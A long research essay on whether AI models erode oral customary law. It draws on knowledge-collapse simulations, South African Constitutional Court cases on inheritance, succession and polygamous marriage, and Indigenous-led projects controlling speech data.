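Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn in the traditional way, learn through AI or not learn at all. Those who learn in the traditional way draw a point at random from the whole curve. Learning through AI costs less, but people who choose it draw only from the middle. In the default version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over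 two-fifths of the curve.

All the points that people draw go into a common pool, and public knowledge is a smoothed curve through the latest 100. A person's reward depends on how far their point moves the public curve towards the true one:

reward = H(old public curve, true curve) - H(new public curve, true curve)

The result is then multiplied by a number that differs from person to person, since some people gain more from learning than others. H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap:

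H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √(∫(√p(x) - √q(x))² dx)

If a new point cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward before that adjustment is 0.1.

As more people rely on AI, the tails of the public curve, which represent rare knowledge, thin out, and adding a point from them earns a larger reward. This gives people a reason to preserve rare knowledge. They estimate the reward from past ones and revise their estimates at a speed called the learning rate. Rare knowledge survives if they notice its rising value soon enough and the traditional way of acquiring it is not too expensive compared with AI. It disappears when AI is very cheap, people revise their estimates slowly, or the AI covers only a narrow range.

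With no discount on AI, the public curve was 0.09 from the truth after nine generations. A 20% discount raised the distance to 0.22, and a 50% discount raised it to 0.40. Peterson says the 50% discount left public knowledge 3.2 times further from the truth, but his distances imply about 4.4 times.

The continued narrowing depends on generational turnover. In the default version, a new generation arrives every ten rounds, takes existing public knowledge to be all there is to know, and searches only within it. The limits of the AI's answers then narrow too. When Peterson removed this turnover, the tails still shrank, but the curve eventually stopped narrowing. Varying the interval between generations from 3 to 20 rounds made little difference.

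For custom, the traditional way to learn might be to travel for a day to ask a great-uncle who remembers how families handled an unusual marriage, while the AI might give a free answer about how weddings normally go. The turnover also has a counterpart in custom, since young people who have never seen a family waive the handing over may not think to ask whether it can be waived.

Other assumptions fit custom less well. When Peterson let the AI cover two standard deviations either side of the average, its effect was minimal, so the result depends on how much a model leaves out. He also asked older models what human well-being depends on according to philosophers, and Aristotle made up as much as a fifth of the names and schools of thought in some answers. Naming a region in the prompt raised the evenness of the answers from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 means that every name appears equally often,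 but Yoruba philosophy almost never appeared whatever the prompt. A specific question about Shangaan marriage also steers a model away from the average answer, but that helps only if the model has learned something about Shangaan marriage.

The reward that protects rare knowledge in the simulation may also be weaker for norms. Peterson compares this reward to a patent, which pays an inventor for adding to public knowledge. A person who remembers a rare exception to a marriage custom might win a dispute with it once in twenty years, but gains little from remembering it between disputes.

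A deeper difficulty is that a norm, unlike Peterson's true curve, exists only if people believe in it. If everyone in a village comes to believe that daughters never inherit, that becomes the village's norm, and only a record of the earlier norm could show what had changed.

### When accurate answers are the problem

In Peterson's simulation, harm comes from the narrowness of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their economic model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who work to learn about their own circumstances also add a little to the shared knowledge. When AI gives them good advice about those circumstances, they no longer have a reason to do that work, and the shared knowledge stops growing.

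According to an account of the research from MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. If the shared stock of knowledge falls below a critical level, learning and knowledge decline together.

Oral practice fits this mechanism rather well. When a man attends a hearing to settle his own quarrel, thirty neighbours also see how the norms apply, which they would miss if he settled it with advice from his phone. A better model would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

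However, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this result depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also criticises their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. That assumption looks weak for mathematics, where AI now proves major theorems, but it is more reasonable for norms, because nothing a model writes becomes a village's norm until the villagers start holding one another to it.

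Correction by other people could interrupt either kind of decline. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that low-effort copying can spread through a population without leaving it better off, because copiers do not track changes for themselves. Adding an AI that learned from the population's average did not remove the paradox, but letting people learn afresh after a failed copy did.

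People who follow wrong advice about a custom can find out quickly. If a groom's family follows a chatbot's advice and brings the wrong gifts, the bride's aunts will tell them. This protection depends on someone present recognising the error, so it fails if both families asked the same chatbot or if the aunts who knew the custom have died.

### Feedback through AI-written text

Models may also learn from what earlier models wrote. *Holes in the web* describes a loop in which AI text fills the internet, new models train on it, and uncommon knowledge becomes harder to find. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated a faster version, in which a model searches for documents and finds ones it wrote itself. The answers narrowed even though the model wasn't retrained.

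*RAG Collapse* also explains why software that detects AI text would not prevent this. A writer may ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write the article unaided, so the text is human-written even though the model chose the films. A wedding blogger could do the same with "the seven steps of a Zulu marriage". Writers who copied from the same few sources caused similar problems before AI, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

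MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, had asked for its closure because people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of it, often with machine translation. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Developers rely heavily on Wikipedia for languages with little other text, so errors in these articles can pass into later models. The report is good evidence of poor data, but it does not show that any Greenlandic custom has changed.

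Forecasts that models will steadily degrade by training on one another's output deserve some scepticism. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research, some of them conflicting. They concluded that several of the best-known scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. But they were concerned with how well future models perform, and a model could perform very well overall even after a rare custom had dropped out of its data.

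*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes relying on a variety of models as protection. But Fukui's four models shared 172 errors, which suggests that this protection is limited. Models from rival companies may differ less than their number implies because they learn from much the same written record.

AI can also make people's own writing more alike. In Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a preference-tuned version of GPT-3. The essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less diverse as a group, while using GPT-3 had no such effect. This fits the evidence that tuning narrows what models produce.

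In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write on topics such as a favourite food or festival. AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in style and changed some of what they described. A festival account written this way and published online would appear under an Indian author's name but include some assumptions built into the model. The experiment tested short pieces of writing, and it presumably did not change how participants celebrated their festivals.

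### Other causes of decline

Oral practice was under pressure long before chatbots existed. Dennison's essay gives the example of the Neerugantis, the community that distributed Bengaluru's lake water. Distant dams, private wells and the water-intensive crops of the 1960s left them with little to manage, and many moved away to find other work. Dennison's claim that AI speeds up such losses still needs evidence, because AI may have little left to displace once few people follow a practice.

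State law is another old cause. According to allAfrica's *Amaxhosa King Calls On Academics to End Centuries of Sidelining Customary Law* (2026), King Vulikhaya Sigcawu blames colonial legal systems based on Roman-Dutch and British law for marginalising African customary law. In her 2025 *Scarman Lecture*, South Africa's chief justice, Mandisa Maya, also traces its poor treatment to the start of colonial rule. Universities have contributed too. Radebe's *Embracing Living Customary Law* (2025) criticises teaching that relies on codified versions of custom, which are often out of date or shaped by colonial influence. A magistrate taught this way could misunderstand living customary law without ever using a chatbot.

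Schooling and migration to cities probably matter more than any of these, because they take young people away from where elders hear disputes. A grandson who boards at school all week misses the hearings whether or not he owns a phone. Once he has moved to Johannesburg, a chatbot may become his main source on a custom he would otherwise have ignored, and even a simplified answer could prompt him to call his grandmother.

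The communities with the least text online may also use AI the least, since they face poor internet access, weak support for their languages and high token costs. This would protect them from direct influence for a while, but not from the effects of other people's use. A land officer, an aid worker or a cousin in the city can ask a chatbot about a village where nobody has ever used one. And some services, such as the farming chatbot that Dennison describes, already reach large numbers of rural people.

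Spoken interfaces could support oral practice or displace it. A person who cannot read could use one to hear a recording of how a late headman reasoned about a similar quarrel. The same device could give a two-sentence rule to a child who would otherwise have asked an aunt. The effect will depend on what the device plays and whether people listen together.

### What would show that AI caused a loss

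To tell whether AI answers were displacing oral practice, researchers would need a record of that practice from before people in a community used chatbots. It should cover how families settled a particular kind of dispute, how much the outcomes varied, whom they consulted and what reasons they gave. Comaroff and Roberts's cases would be a model for the level of detail, but they are far too old to serve as the baseline. A fall in the number of customary hearings after ChatGPT appeared would prove very little, because much else was changing too.

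The researchers would then follow similar communities that started using chatbots at different times, recording school attendance, migration and changes in state law. They would also have to save the chatbots' answers at the time, because nobody can query old models once companies withdraw them.

The best test would use the chatbots' mistakes. Suppose the models in use answer correctly about greeting in-laws but wrongly say that a marriage always needs a handing over. Schooling and migration should weaken both customs, but if AI is responsible, families who use chatbots should become stricter about the handing over while their greetings change no faster than anyone else's. A new model that corrected the mistake would allow a second test, because the strictness should then stop spreading. Interviews could help establish whether families learned the rule from a chatbot or from someone else,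 such as a pastor who had taught it for years.

Even a clear effect would not by itself show a loss, because norms also change through oral practice. The Kgatla changed how they divided inheritances in the 1960s after open argument about their chief's rulings, and few people would call that a loss to oral practice. To show a loss, researchers would have to find that people could no longer state the older norm or invoke it in a dispute, or that they had stopped deciding such matters by talking them over. Some of this would take a generation to observe, so there is good reason to record the baseline now.

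## Whether unwritten practice should carry more weight

Giving unwritten practice more weight can mean treating it as better evidence of a community's norms or as a stronger reason to follow them. A model that neglects a community's practice is missing information it should have, but that does not mean the model should follow the practice. The practice may be cruel, or many of the people who live by it may want it to end. South Africa's Constitutional Court has had to consider both kinds of weight, because the constitution requires courts to apply customary law but makes that law subject to the constitution, including the Bill of Rights.

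### Accuracy, self-government and change

The simplest reason to give practice more weight is that codified statements are often wrong about what people do. In the South African inheritance case *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), Deputy Chief Justice Langa wrote that official customary law was "generally a poor reflection, if not a distortion" of the true law. Statutes, textbooks and judgments had recorded the rules of succession without allowing for change. In the textbooks, the eldest son was the heir, but the country's law reform commission had reported that widows often took over their husbands' land, especially if they had young children, and that youngest sons might be replacing eldest sons as heirs.

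A community also has a claim to decide its own norms, and that claim was central to *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008). *The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws* (Mmusinyane, 2009) recounts the case. The Valoyi, a community in Limpopo province, had passed the position of hosi, or chief, down the male line for five generations. When Hosi Fofoza Nwamitwa died in 1968, he left an adult daughter, Ms Shilubana, but no son, so his brother Richard succeeded him. In 1996 the royal council unanimously resolved that a woman could inherit the position and that it should return to Fofoza's line through Ms Shilubana. When Richard died in 2001, his son Sidwell went to court to claim the position.

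Two lower courts sided with Sidwell because Valoyi custom had not allowed a woman to be hosi. The Constitutional Court overruled them, reasoning that if the Valoyi authorities could only apply the old rule, nobody in the community could bring its customs into line with the constitution. The court accepted the council's resolution, and the later decision of the royal family, the tribal council and local organisations to proclaim Ms Shilubana hosi, as proof of present practice.

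*Shilubana* also supports the argument that custom must be free to change. High courts had traditionally recognised a custom only if it was long-established, reasonable, uniformly observed and certain. According to Osman, the Constitutional Court rejected this test because requiring a long history would prevent courts from recognising new developments. It told judges to consider past practice and then the community's right to change it, balancing that right against legal certainty, existing entitlements and constitutional rights.

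These arguments give AI developers less support than they may seem to. A model trained on a perfect record of five generations of Valoyi practice would have output that Ms Shilubana could not be hosi, and more data of the same kind would only have increased its confidence. Self-government is a reason to let the Valoyi decide, but it gives a company's model no authority to decide for them, however much Valoyi speech the model was trained on.

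### When practice is unjust

The most serious objection is that a practice can harm people whom written rights would protect. Under the rule of male primogeniture that the court considered in *Bhe*, only a male relative could inherit from a person who died without a will. If a man had daughters but no sons, his father inherited, and after him his father's male descendants. The heir also took on the dead man's duty to support the family, but by 2004 many heirs lived elsewhere and took the property without supporting the family. The law reform commission found that families often evicted widows or let them stay only on sufferance.

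The court held that the rule violated women's rights to equality and dignity and discriminated unfairly against children born outside marriage. It struck down both the rule, as it applied to inheritance, and the section of a 1927 statute that imposed a separate system of inheritance on Africans.

Defenders of practice can reply that the court struck down a written version of custom. Langa quoted the legal scholar Nhlapo, who argued that colonial rule had exaggerated the patriarchal side of African custom, for example by recognising the male head of the household as the only owner of property and ignoring wives' strong rights to use land. If widows were already taking over their husbands' farms, living practice may have been fairer than the written rule.

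The reply is good, but it did not give the court a rule to apply. The evidence of living practice was mainly a researcher's affidavit, the commission's report and a legal scholar's published work. These showed that families were departing from the official rule, but in ad hoc ways that varied from family to family. Langa concluded that the court had too little evidence to establish the true content of the living law.

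Some of the lawyers proposed that courts treat the exceptions as the new rule and develop it case by case. Langa saw considerable merit in this but rejected it, because change would be slow, similar cases might end differently, and magistrates would tend to keep applying the old rule. The court instead extended the general statute on inheritance to these estates, so that spouses and children would inherit, and adapted it for men with more than one wife. It intended this to last only until Parliament acted.

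The solution had a drawback. Opponents argued that the statute assumed a nuclear family and that applying it would wipe out the customary law of succession. But a flexible practice helps a widow most when her in-laws are generous, and if they want to evict her, she needs a rule she can enforce.

### Who may state a custom

No one person speaks for a practice, and the people who describe it may have an interest in how it is described. Diala and Kangwa (2019) illustrate this with invented conversations between a colonial officer, his interpreter and an elderly family head. When the officer asks about inheritance, the interpreter tells the old man to skip the long stories and name the heir. He names the eldest son and never gets to explain that the son must care for everyone who depended on the dead man. In a conversation about divorce, the old man leaves out a wife's right to take back the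 gifts her own family gave her, although nobody stops him.

In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (reported as *MM v MN and Another*; Froneman, Khampepe and Skweyiya, 2013), the Constitutional Court tried to avoid relying on one such account. Modjadji Mayelane said that she had married Hlengani Moyana in 1984. He died in 2009, and Mphephu Ngwenyama then claimed that she had married him in 2008. Ms Mayelane argued that Tsonga custom required a first wife's consent to a later marriage, and that her husband had neither told her about this one nor asked for her consent. Her brother-in-law supported her under oath, and Ms Ngwenyama did not dispute what they said about the custom.

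Most of the judges thought a litigant's unchallenged account was not enough to establish a rule for a whole community, so they asked for more evidence. *Sailing Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen, 2014) describes the nine sworn statements discussed in the judgment and classifies them by whether the witness thought the first wife had to consent.

| Witnesses | Yes | No | Uncertain |
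|---|---|---|---|
| Three people in polygamous marriages, one of them also a traditional leader | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| An adviser to traditional leaders and a member of a commission on leadership disputes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two headmen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An anthropologist and a law academic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three witnesses in polygamous marriages thought that consent was necessary, and four of the other six did not. Nine people are too few to establish a pattern, but a researcher who had interviewed only officials would have recorded a different custom. Sorting the answers into "yes" and "no" also leaves out important qualifications. The headman in the "yes" column added that a wife who refused unreasonably would be sent to her parents' home to reconsider, and that if she still refused, her husband could marry anyway or divorce her.

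The ten judges agreed that the second marriage was invalid but drew different conclusions from the evidence. Six found that a husband had to inform his first wife but did not need her consent. Three found that custom already required her consent. Justice Zondo thought the new statements could not settle the question and would have relied on Ms Mayelane's undisputed account. In his view, anyone who knew a custom could give evidence of it, even without a position of authority.

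Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen argue that the evidence did not support the majority's finding. They also ask whether telling the first wife was a legal requirement or a courtesy, like asking a father for his daughter's hand. In the case note *Ascertainment of customary law*, Osman prefers the majority's method to relying on one litigant, but points out that only one of the nine statements came from a woman, although the matter directly affects women.

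Elders, men and chiefs can control an oral account as firmly as scholars control a text. This is a weak reason to return to textbooks, because many of them rest on what similar men told earlier researchers. Relying on them would keep the bias and make it harder to see who had spoken. A researcher who interviews a headman can at least ask him for his reasons and ask his wives for their own accounts.

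*Shilubana* leaves a harder problem, because the court relied on the community's own authorities to change its custom. Ms Shilubana's council supported her, but a woman whose council was hostile might have no one to speak for her. Huizenga (2019) reports that critics argue land remains insecure for millions of rural South Africans who live under undemocratic chiefs. The later *Maledu* judgment, which the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes, dealt with a similar problem in a mining dispute. It required the consent of the people whose land rights the mine would affect, so their leaders' agreement was not enough. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who had a chief's account of a custom would still need to hear from the people it disadvantages.

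### Notice, challenge and choice

People can look up a written rule before they act, and they can challenge it in court. The majority in *Mayelane* developed Tsonga customary law so that a man's future marriages would be invalid without his first wife's consent. It did not apply this to existing marriages because that might have been unfair to people who had married under the old rule. Daily Maverick (2013) reported that the court also ordered that a summary be circulated to the Houses of Traditional Leaders, the official bodies that represent chiefs. A supporter of the ruling told the newspaper that publicising it widely enough would be "a huge job".

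Publishing a rule gives notice only to the people the publication reaches. People who attend hearings learn unwritten norms there and can dispute them, as many Kgatla disputed their chief's rulings on inheritance. Written law can also lack openness. Dafel (2013), in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women’s Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)*, notes that the court developed the consent requirement although no party had asked it to, and without hearing argument on the point.

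A written rule can also spread beyond the community whose custom a court examined. GroundUp's *Court annuls man's second marriage because his first wife did not consent* reports that in a 2025 case, a high court relied on *Mayelane* to annul a man's second marriage. *Mayelane* concerned Tsonga custom, but his marriages had followed Bapedi and Swati rites. The law blog familylaws.co.za reports that the judge saw no need to re-examine different groups' practices because the Constitutional Court had already done so with the help of experts and traditional leaders.

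The constitutional reasoning in *Mayelane* applies beyond the Tsonga because Swati wives have the same rights to equality and dignity, but the nine witnesses' evidence about Tsonga marriage does not show what Swati custom is. A model that learned from the 2025 ruling could correctly tell a Swati couple that the law requires the first wife's consent, but would have no basis for adding that Swati families had always required it.

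Members of a community may also prefer the written rule. Ms Mayelane went to court to protect her position as a wife, and the women behind *Bhe* asked judges to set aside a custom that disinherited them. When the Valoyi council changed the succession, its resolution cited the constitution and declared that a daughter could inherit "since she is also equal to a male child". An AI that treated such people as less authentic members of their communities would be taking sides in an internal dispute.

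Other members prefer customary institutions. Fombad argues in *Reconciling Customary Law and Modern Governance* that most rural Africans would rather take their disputes to customary courts, and cites an estimate that these courts decide between 55% and 90% of the cases that reach a court in South Sudan. These figures do not show that people prefer customary rules, because a customary court may be the only one nearby or the only one they can afford. A model should not infer from someone's ethnic group which rules they want to live by.

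### Describing, advising and acting

An AI system might describe a norm, advise someone who lives under it, or act on it. Osman draws a similar distinction for judges, between finding out what a custom is and deciding whether to apply it, and criticises courts for confusing the two.

In *Hlophe v Mahlalela* (1998), a high court had to decide custody of a child whose mother's lobolo had not been fully paid. The child's grandparents, published sources and an expert witness who was a Swazi chief's daughter all supported a rule that the child went to the maternal grandmother. The court doubted this evidence because it seemed cultural rather than legal. Osman suspects that the court did not want to apply the rule, and argues that it could have accepted that the rule existed but refused to enforce it.

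The same year, in *Mabena v Letsoalo*, another high court made roughly the opposite mistake. It accepted that a mother could negotiate her daughter's lobolo, although the only direct evidence of this custom came from the daughter, who also testified that customs differ from person to person. Osman thinks the court was eager to recognise the rule because it benefited women.

Unwritten practice has its strongest claim to more weight when a model is describing custom, because a norm that people follow exists whether or not anyone approves of it. A model could repeat the mistake in *Hlophe* by denying that a harmful custom exists, or the one in *Mabena* by presenting a welcome exception as the general rule. A good description of Tsonga marriage would say who the witnesses were and report that they disagreed about consent. It would then give the consent requirement separately, as a change that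 the court made in 2013.

**Advising.** A person who asks for advice usually has to live with both the practice and the law. Suppose a Tsonga woman asks a model whether her husband may take a second wife. If the model told her only that the law requires her consent, she might be unprepared when relatives pressed her to agree or sent her to her parents. If it described only the practice, she might give in without knowing that she could refuse. The model should explain both and ask what she wants, since she may care more about staying on good terms with the family than about winning in court, or the reverse. Practice matters a great deal here, but mostly as information about what other people will do.

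The case for relying on unwritten practice is weakest when a system can act to change someone's rights, for example by transferring a dead man's house to an heir. The people who lose may never have had a chance to dispute the system's account of the custom, and the transfer can be hard to reverse. Even in *Bhe*, the court left completed transfers in place if the heir had not known that anyone was challenging the law. A system that handles estates should therefore follow the enforceable law and pass disputes about custom to a person who can hear both sides.

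The enforceable law may depend on practice, as it did in Mr Mkabi's case. An AI could help an official register customary marriages by collecting the families' accounts and pointing out where they conflict, but it should not decide on its own that a missing ceremony makes a marriage void.

When little is at stake and everyone affected agrees, an AI can follow custom. If two families ask it to plan their lobolo talks and tell it that the bride's uncle speaks first, it has no reason to look for a different order in a textbook.

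## Ways of bringing oral practice into AI, and their costs

Two families planning lobola talks can tell an AI assistant who speaks first, but if a user does not know the custom, the assistant has to learn it another way. Some researchers record speech and make it searchable. Some communities insist on controlling such recordings, and some write down their customs for their own courts. Researchers have also begun to test whether an AI agent can learn a group's norms by taking part in the group.

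### From village speech to an answer

*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* proposes "culture sensing", a method that starts with unscripted speech from sources such as community radio. Speech recognition software transcribes the recordings, and a language model retrieves passages from the transcripts to answer questions. The researchers also compare how villagers and mainstream sources use the same words, to see where their views differ.

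The researchers have built two applications in Karnataka. Graama Kannada searches recordings from Namma Halli Radio, whose archive, according to IIIT Bangalore, is only a few hours long. The search accepts approximate matches, so a user can find a word that the software has misspelt, but this does not help when villagers use a different word. Money, for example, is called *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad, in the north of the state.

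The other application covers what rural people know about growing sandalwood. A user who asks a question gets a written summary. IIIT Bangalore's *Parichaya* explains that the user can also listen to the recordings that contain the answer. A listener may hear a speaker hesitate or a neighbour object, which a short summary would probably leave out.

Recordings can show where everyday tradition departs from scripture. Global Voices' *How citizen archivists in South Asia confront the online marginalization* (2025) mentions folk songs in Angika, a language of India and Nepal, in which someone robs the god Shiva while he naps.

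A system can also work for an unwritten language. *Cultivating Spoken Language Technologies for Unwritten Languages* (Reitmaier, Kalarikalayil Raju and colleagues, 2024) describes three visits to a Banjara farming community in Maharashtra, India, that speaks Gormati, a language with no script of its own. Residents recorded spoken descriptions of photographs, and the researchers built an application that matches a spoken question to these descriptions and shows the right photograph. The application needed less than four hours of speech and gave reliable results when residents tried it.

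The researchers decided against using existing Gormati word lists and dictionaries because the community's practices differed from published descriptions. They also avoided menus, which require users to sort what they want into categories before asking for it.

After the first visit, the team narrowed the project to speech about topics such as farming instead of open-ended conversation. A photograph of a plough is a good way to find a recording about ploughing, but it is hard to imagine one that would lead to a recording about what a man owes his father-in-law. Most elders in the community also had no phone or shared a basic one, so the people who knew most about custom would have had the least chance to correct the recordings.

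Transcription cost is another limit. *VAANI*, a large collection of Indian speech, has transcripts for only 2,043 of its 31,255 hours. Software can transcribe the rest cheaply, but it makes the most mistakes with dialect, noise and overlapping speech, all of which are common at village hearings.

### When a recording becomes the rule

Suppose an elder in Karnataka says on a recording in 2026 that a girl should marry her mother's brother if he is willing. Twenty years later, a family could play the recording to a young woman as proof of what custom requires, even if most of her relatives no longer expected such marriages. The Tiv had this problem with genealogies that British officials wrote down. A recording might be even harder to dispute because it preserves the voice of someone the family respected.

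Summaries and categories make the problem worse. The sandalwood project also aims to build "ontologies", formal schemes of the things in a subject and how they relate. This is reasonable for a tree, but a similar scheme for marriage would have to specify whether handing over the bride is part of the marriage or a celebration of it, a question the Tsambo and Mkabi families disputed in court.

Converting testimony from one form to another can also damage it. In *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) used AI to turn 82 oral-history interviews into sequences of six images. In most cases, planning the scenes conflicted with preserving the speaker's narrative. The study was about memories and pictures, but using a program to summarise a dispute involves a similar trade-off.

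An archive can reduce these risks by keeping several accounts of the same custom, including those of women and younger people, and by recording when and where each person spoke and who else was present. It can also let people add objections later and play them with the original recording. Without these steps, a recording project could repeat the mistake of the colonial surveys of custom in Punjab.

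*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* recommends that people check what such systems produce. One person who knows the dialect can correct a wrong word, but judging whether an answer fairly represents the village requires people who disagree with one another.

### Te Hiku Media and the control of data

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. Five iwi, or tribes, own it collectively, according to a media release from RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku builds its AI models only from material that people contributed with full consent. Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of Māori speech from more than 30 years of recordings, and the contributors keep ownership.

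Speech recognition is the main result so far. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. If these figures measure word accuracy, the software gets about one Māori word in twelve wrong. That is good enough for searching an archive, but missing a "not" when transcribing a norm would reverse its meaning.

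Te Hiku shares its tools under a kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. The licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku describes guardianship, Māori self-determination and control of data as connected. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Te Hiku's co-director Peter-Lucas Jones comparing data to land and warning that Indigenous people who lose control of their data will be landless in the digital world too.

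The RNZ release also lists conditions for using Te Hiku's tools on archive recordings. Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings in a form the parties have not agreed to, and a review must check how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

Keegan, a university researcher, has been more restrictive with a model that speaks Māori. According to Telkom University, Keegan decided not to release it publicly and is discussing guardianship with the three iwi of Katipa, the speaker behind the voice. A Wellington company has donated a year of hosting and computing power. Te Hiku's language platform, Papa Reo, has seven years of government funding, starting in 2020. Community control therefore still depends on outside money, and a community without a broadcaster or a sympathetic university would struggle to copy either project.

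A licence also cannot recall a recording that somebody has already posted on YouTube, and a small broadcaster may be unable to prove that a distant company trained on its archive. Individual consent is another problem. Shedlock, a speaker quoted in The Spinoff, says that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective and that individual ownership of data is a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea. For example, a woman who records the story of her brother's disputed marriage can consent for herself, but he may not want anyone to hear it.

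### Principles, data commons and refusal

*AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of principles that Indigenous people have developed for their data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and OCAP for ownership, control, access and possession. Under both, communities decide what happens to their own data. The researchers reviewed 53 studies from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that AI could help preserve Indigenous knowledge but could also entrench existing biases. They want governments to make the principles legally binding because most AI systems were designed without them.

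A binding law would have to specify who decides for a community. If it gave that power to a chief or council, the accounts of people whom the council had treated badly might never enter the archive. *Shilubana* raised the same difficulty.

On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group, held a meeting in New York on Indigenous people's control of data. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge* (2026) reports that the discussion centred on data commons, shared arrangements through which communities set the terms for access to their linguistic and cultural data. A six-month programme will train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led projects. The meeting produced no binding rules, and AIthropology Lab points out that a technology company took part alongside the communities that should be setting the terms.

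In The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, the organisers say that communities too often have little influence over how others collect and use their data. At a related GovLab webinar, which The Living Library also describes, Indigenous experts discussed data commons as a "middle path" to self-determination. A commons could, for example, let a university use recordings to improve speech recognition but forbid it to build a chatbot that gives advice on marriage. The community would still need a way to check whether the university had kept to the agreement.

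Some people want to decide whether and how to engage with AI before anyone builds anything. In May 2026, fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met in Chiapas, Mexico, to discuss those questions. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) contrasts this meeting with a UNESCO session in October. The session's questions mentioned the danger of fixing living heritage in place, but they were about applications that already existed.

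The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil believes that all languages have an equal right to be used in every sphere. She accepts the use of Indigenous languages in AI in principle, but objects to technology that turns them into vehicles for capitalism. She also complains that states encourage storytelling apps in these languages but not systems for health care or justice. A misunderstanding about custom could do the most harm in those services.

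Refusal protects what a community has not yet disclosed, but it cannot remove what outsiders have already published. If the Tiv kept all new recordings out of AI systems, a model could still describe their marriages from Bohannan's book. Refusal might even make old accounts like this more influential, because the training data would contain nothing newer to counter them.

### Knowledge that not everyone may hear

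Many communities restrict knowledge by season, sex or initiation. Many Navajo families, for example, tell Coyote stories only in winter, and in parts of Aboriginal Australia some ceremonies are only for initiated men or only for women. These restrictions are themselves norms, so a model that recites a Coyote story in summer breaks a norm even if the story is accurate.

Local Contexts, which the Māori researcher Maui Hudson represented at the GovLab webinar, offers labels that communities can attach to digital records. Some mark material as seasonal, as restricted to women or men, or as secret or sacred. A label informs people of the restriction but does not prevent them from opening the file.

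Retrieval suits restricted knowledge better than training does. A retrieval system can keep a recording locked until winter, or open it only to people a women's group has approved. Once a model has trained on the recording, its developer has no reliable way to confine the story to one season or remove it completely. Retrieval is still not fully safe, because somebody has to verify who is asking, technicians may be able to read the files, and any approved listener can copy the answer.

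Sometimes it is best to leave a question to the community. In 1990 a court of the Cheyenne-Arapaho Tribes in Oklahoma received a claim to sacred arrows, but it dismissed the case and left the question to the tribes' customary process. An AI system could similarly decline to answer and suggest that the user ask community members. It may be unable to name the right person, because the identity of those who hold the knowledge can also be private.

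### How tribal courts use written custom

Tribal nations in the United States have their own courts, constitutions and codes, and some have found ways to write about custom without turning all of it into fixed rules. Fletcher's *The Three Lives of Mamengwaa* (2025) surveys their courts' decisions. Fletcher is a citizen of one of these nations and was a judge in several of the cases, so he knows the courts well but is not a neutral observer.

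One approach is to refer to custom in a legal code without describing it there. Under the code of the Kickapoo Traditional Tribe of Texas, tribal law or custom controls when certain provisions are unclear, and a court may hear written or oral testimony about it from a qualified elder or historian. A judge reading the code therefore knows where to look, and the elder can describe the custom as it is now.

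Judges of the Ho-Chunk Nation, in Wisconsin, can consult a separate Traditional Court. In a 2011 case, a judge and the plaintiff met with the Traditional Court, which confirmed that tradition recognised a claim for stealing. In a 2007 case, the nation had no statute on elder abuse, so the court heard from Dennis Funmaker, an elder of the Bear Clan. He explained that younger relatives must take care of elders and that elders are always served first at tribal events. His explanation is now part of a written judgment, but a later court can ask another elder.

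The Navajo Nation's Supreme Court develops custom through its own precedents. In 1971 it ruled on when to recognise a spoken will, and it modified the rule in later cases, including ones in 1978 and 1997. Unlike British judges in India, Navajo judges work within the community whose customs they interpret, and the Navajo legislature can override their common-law rules.

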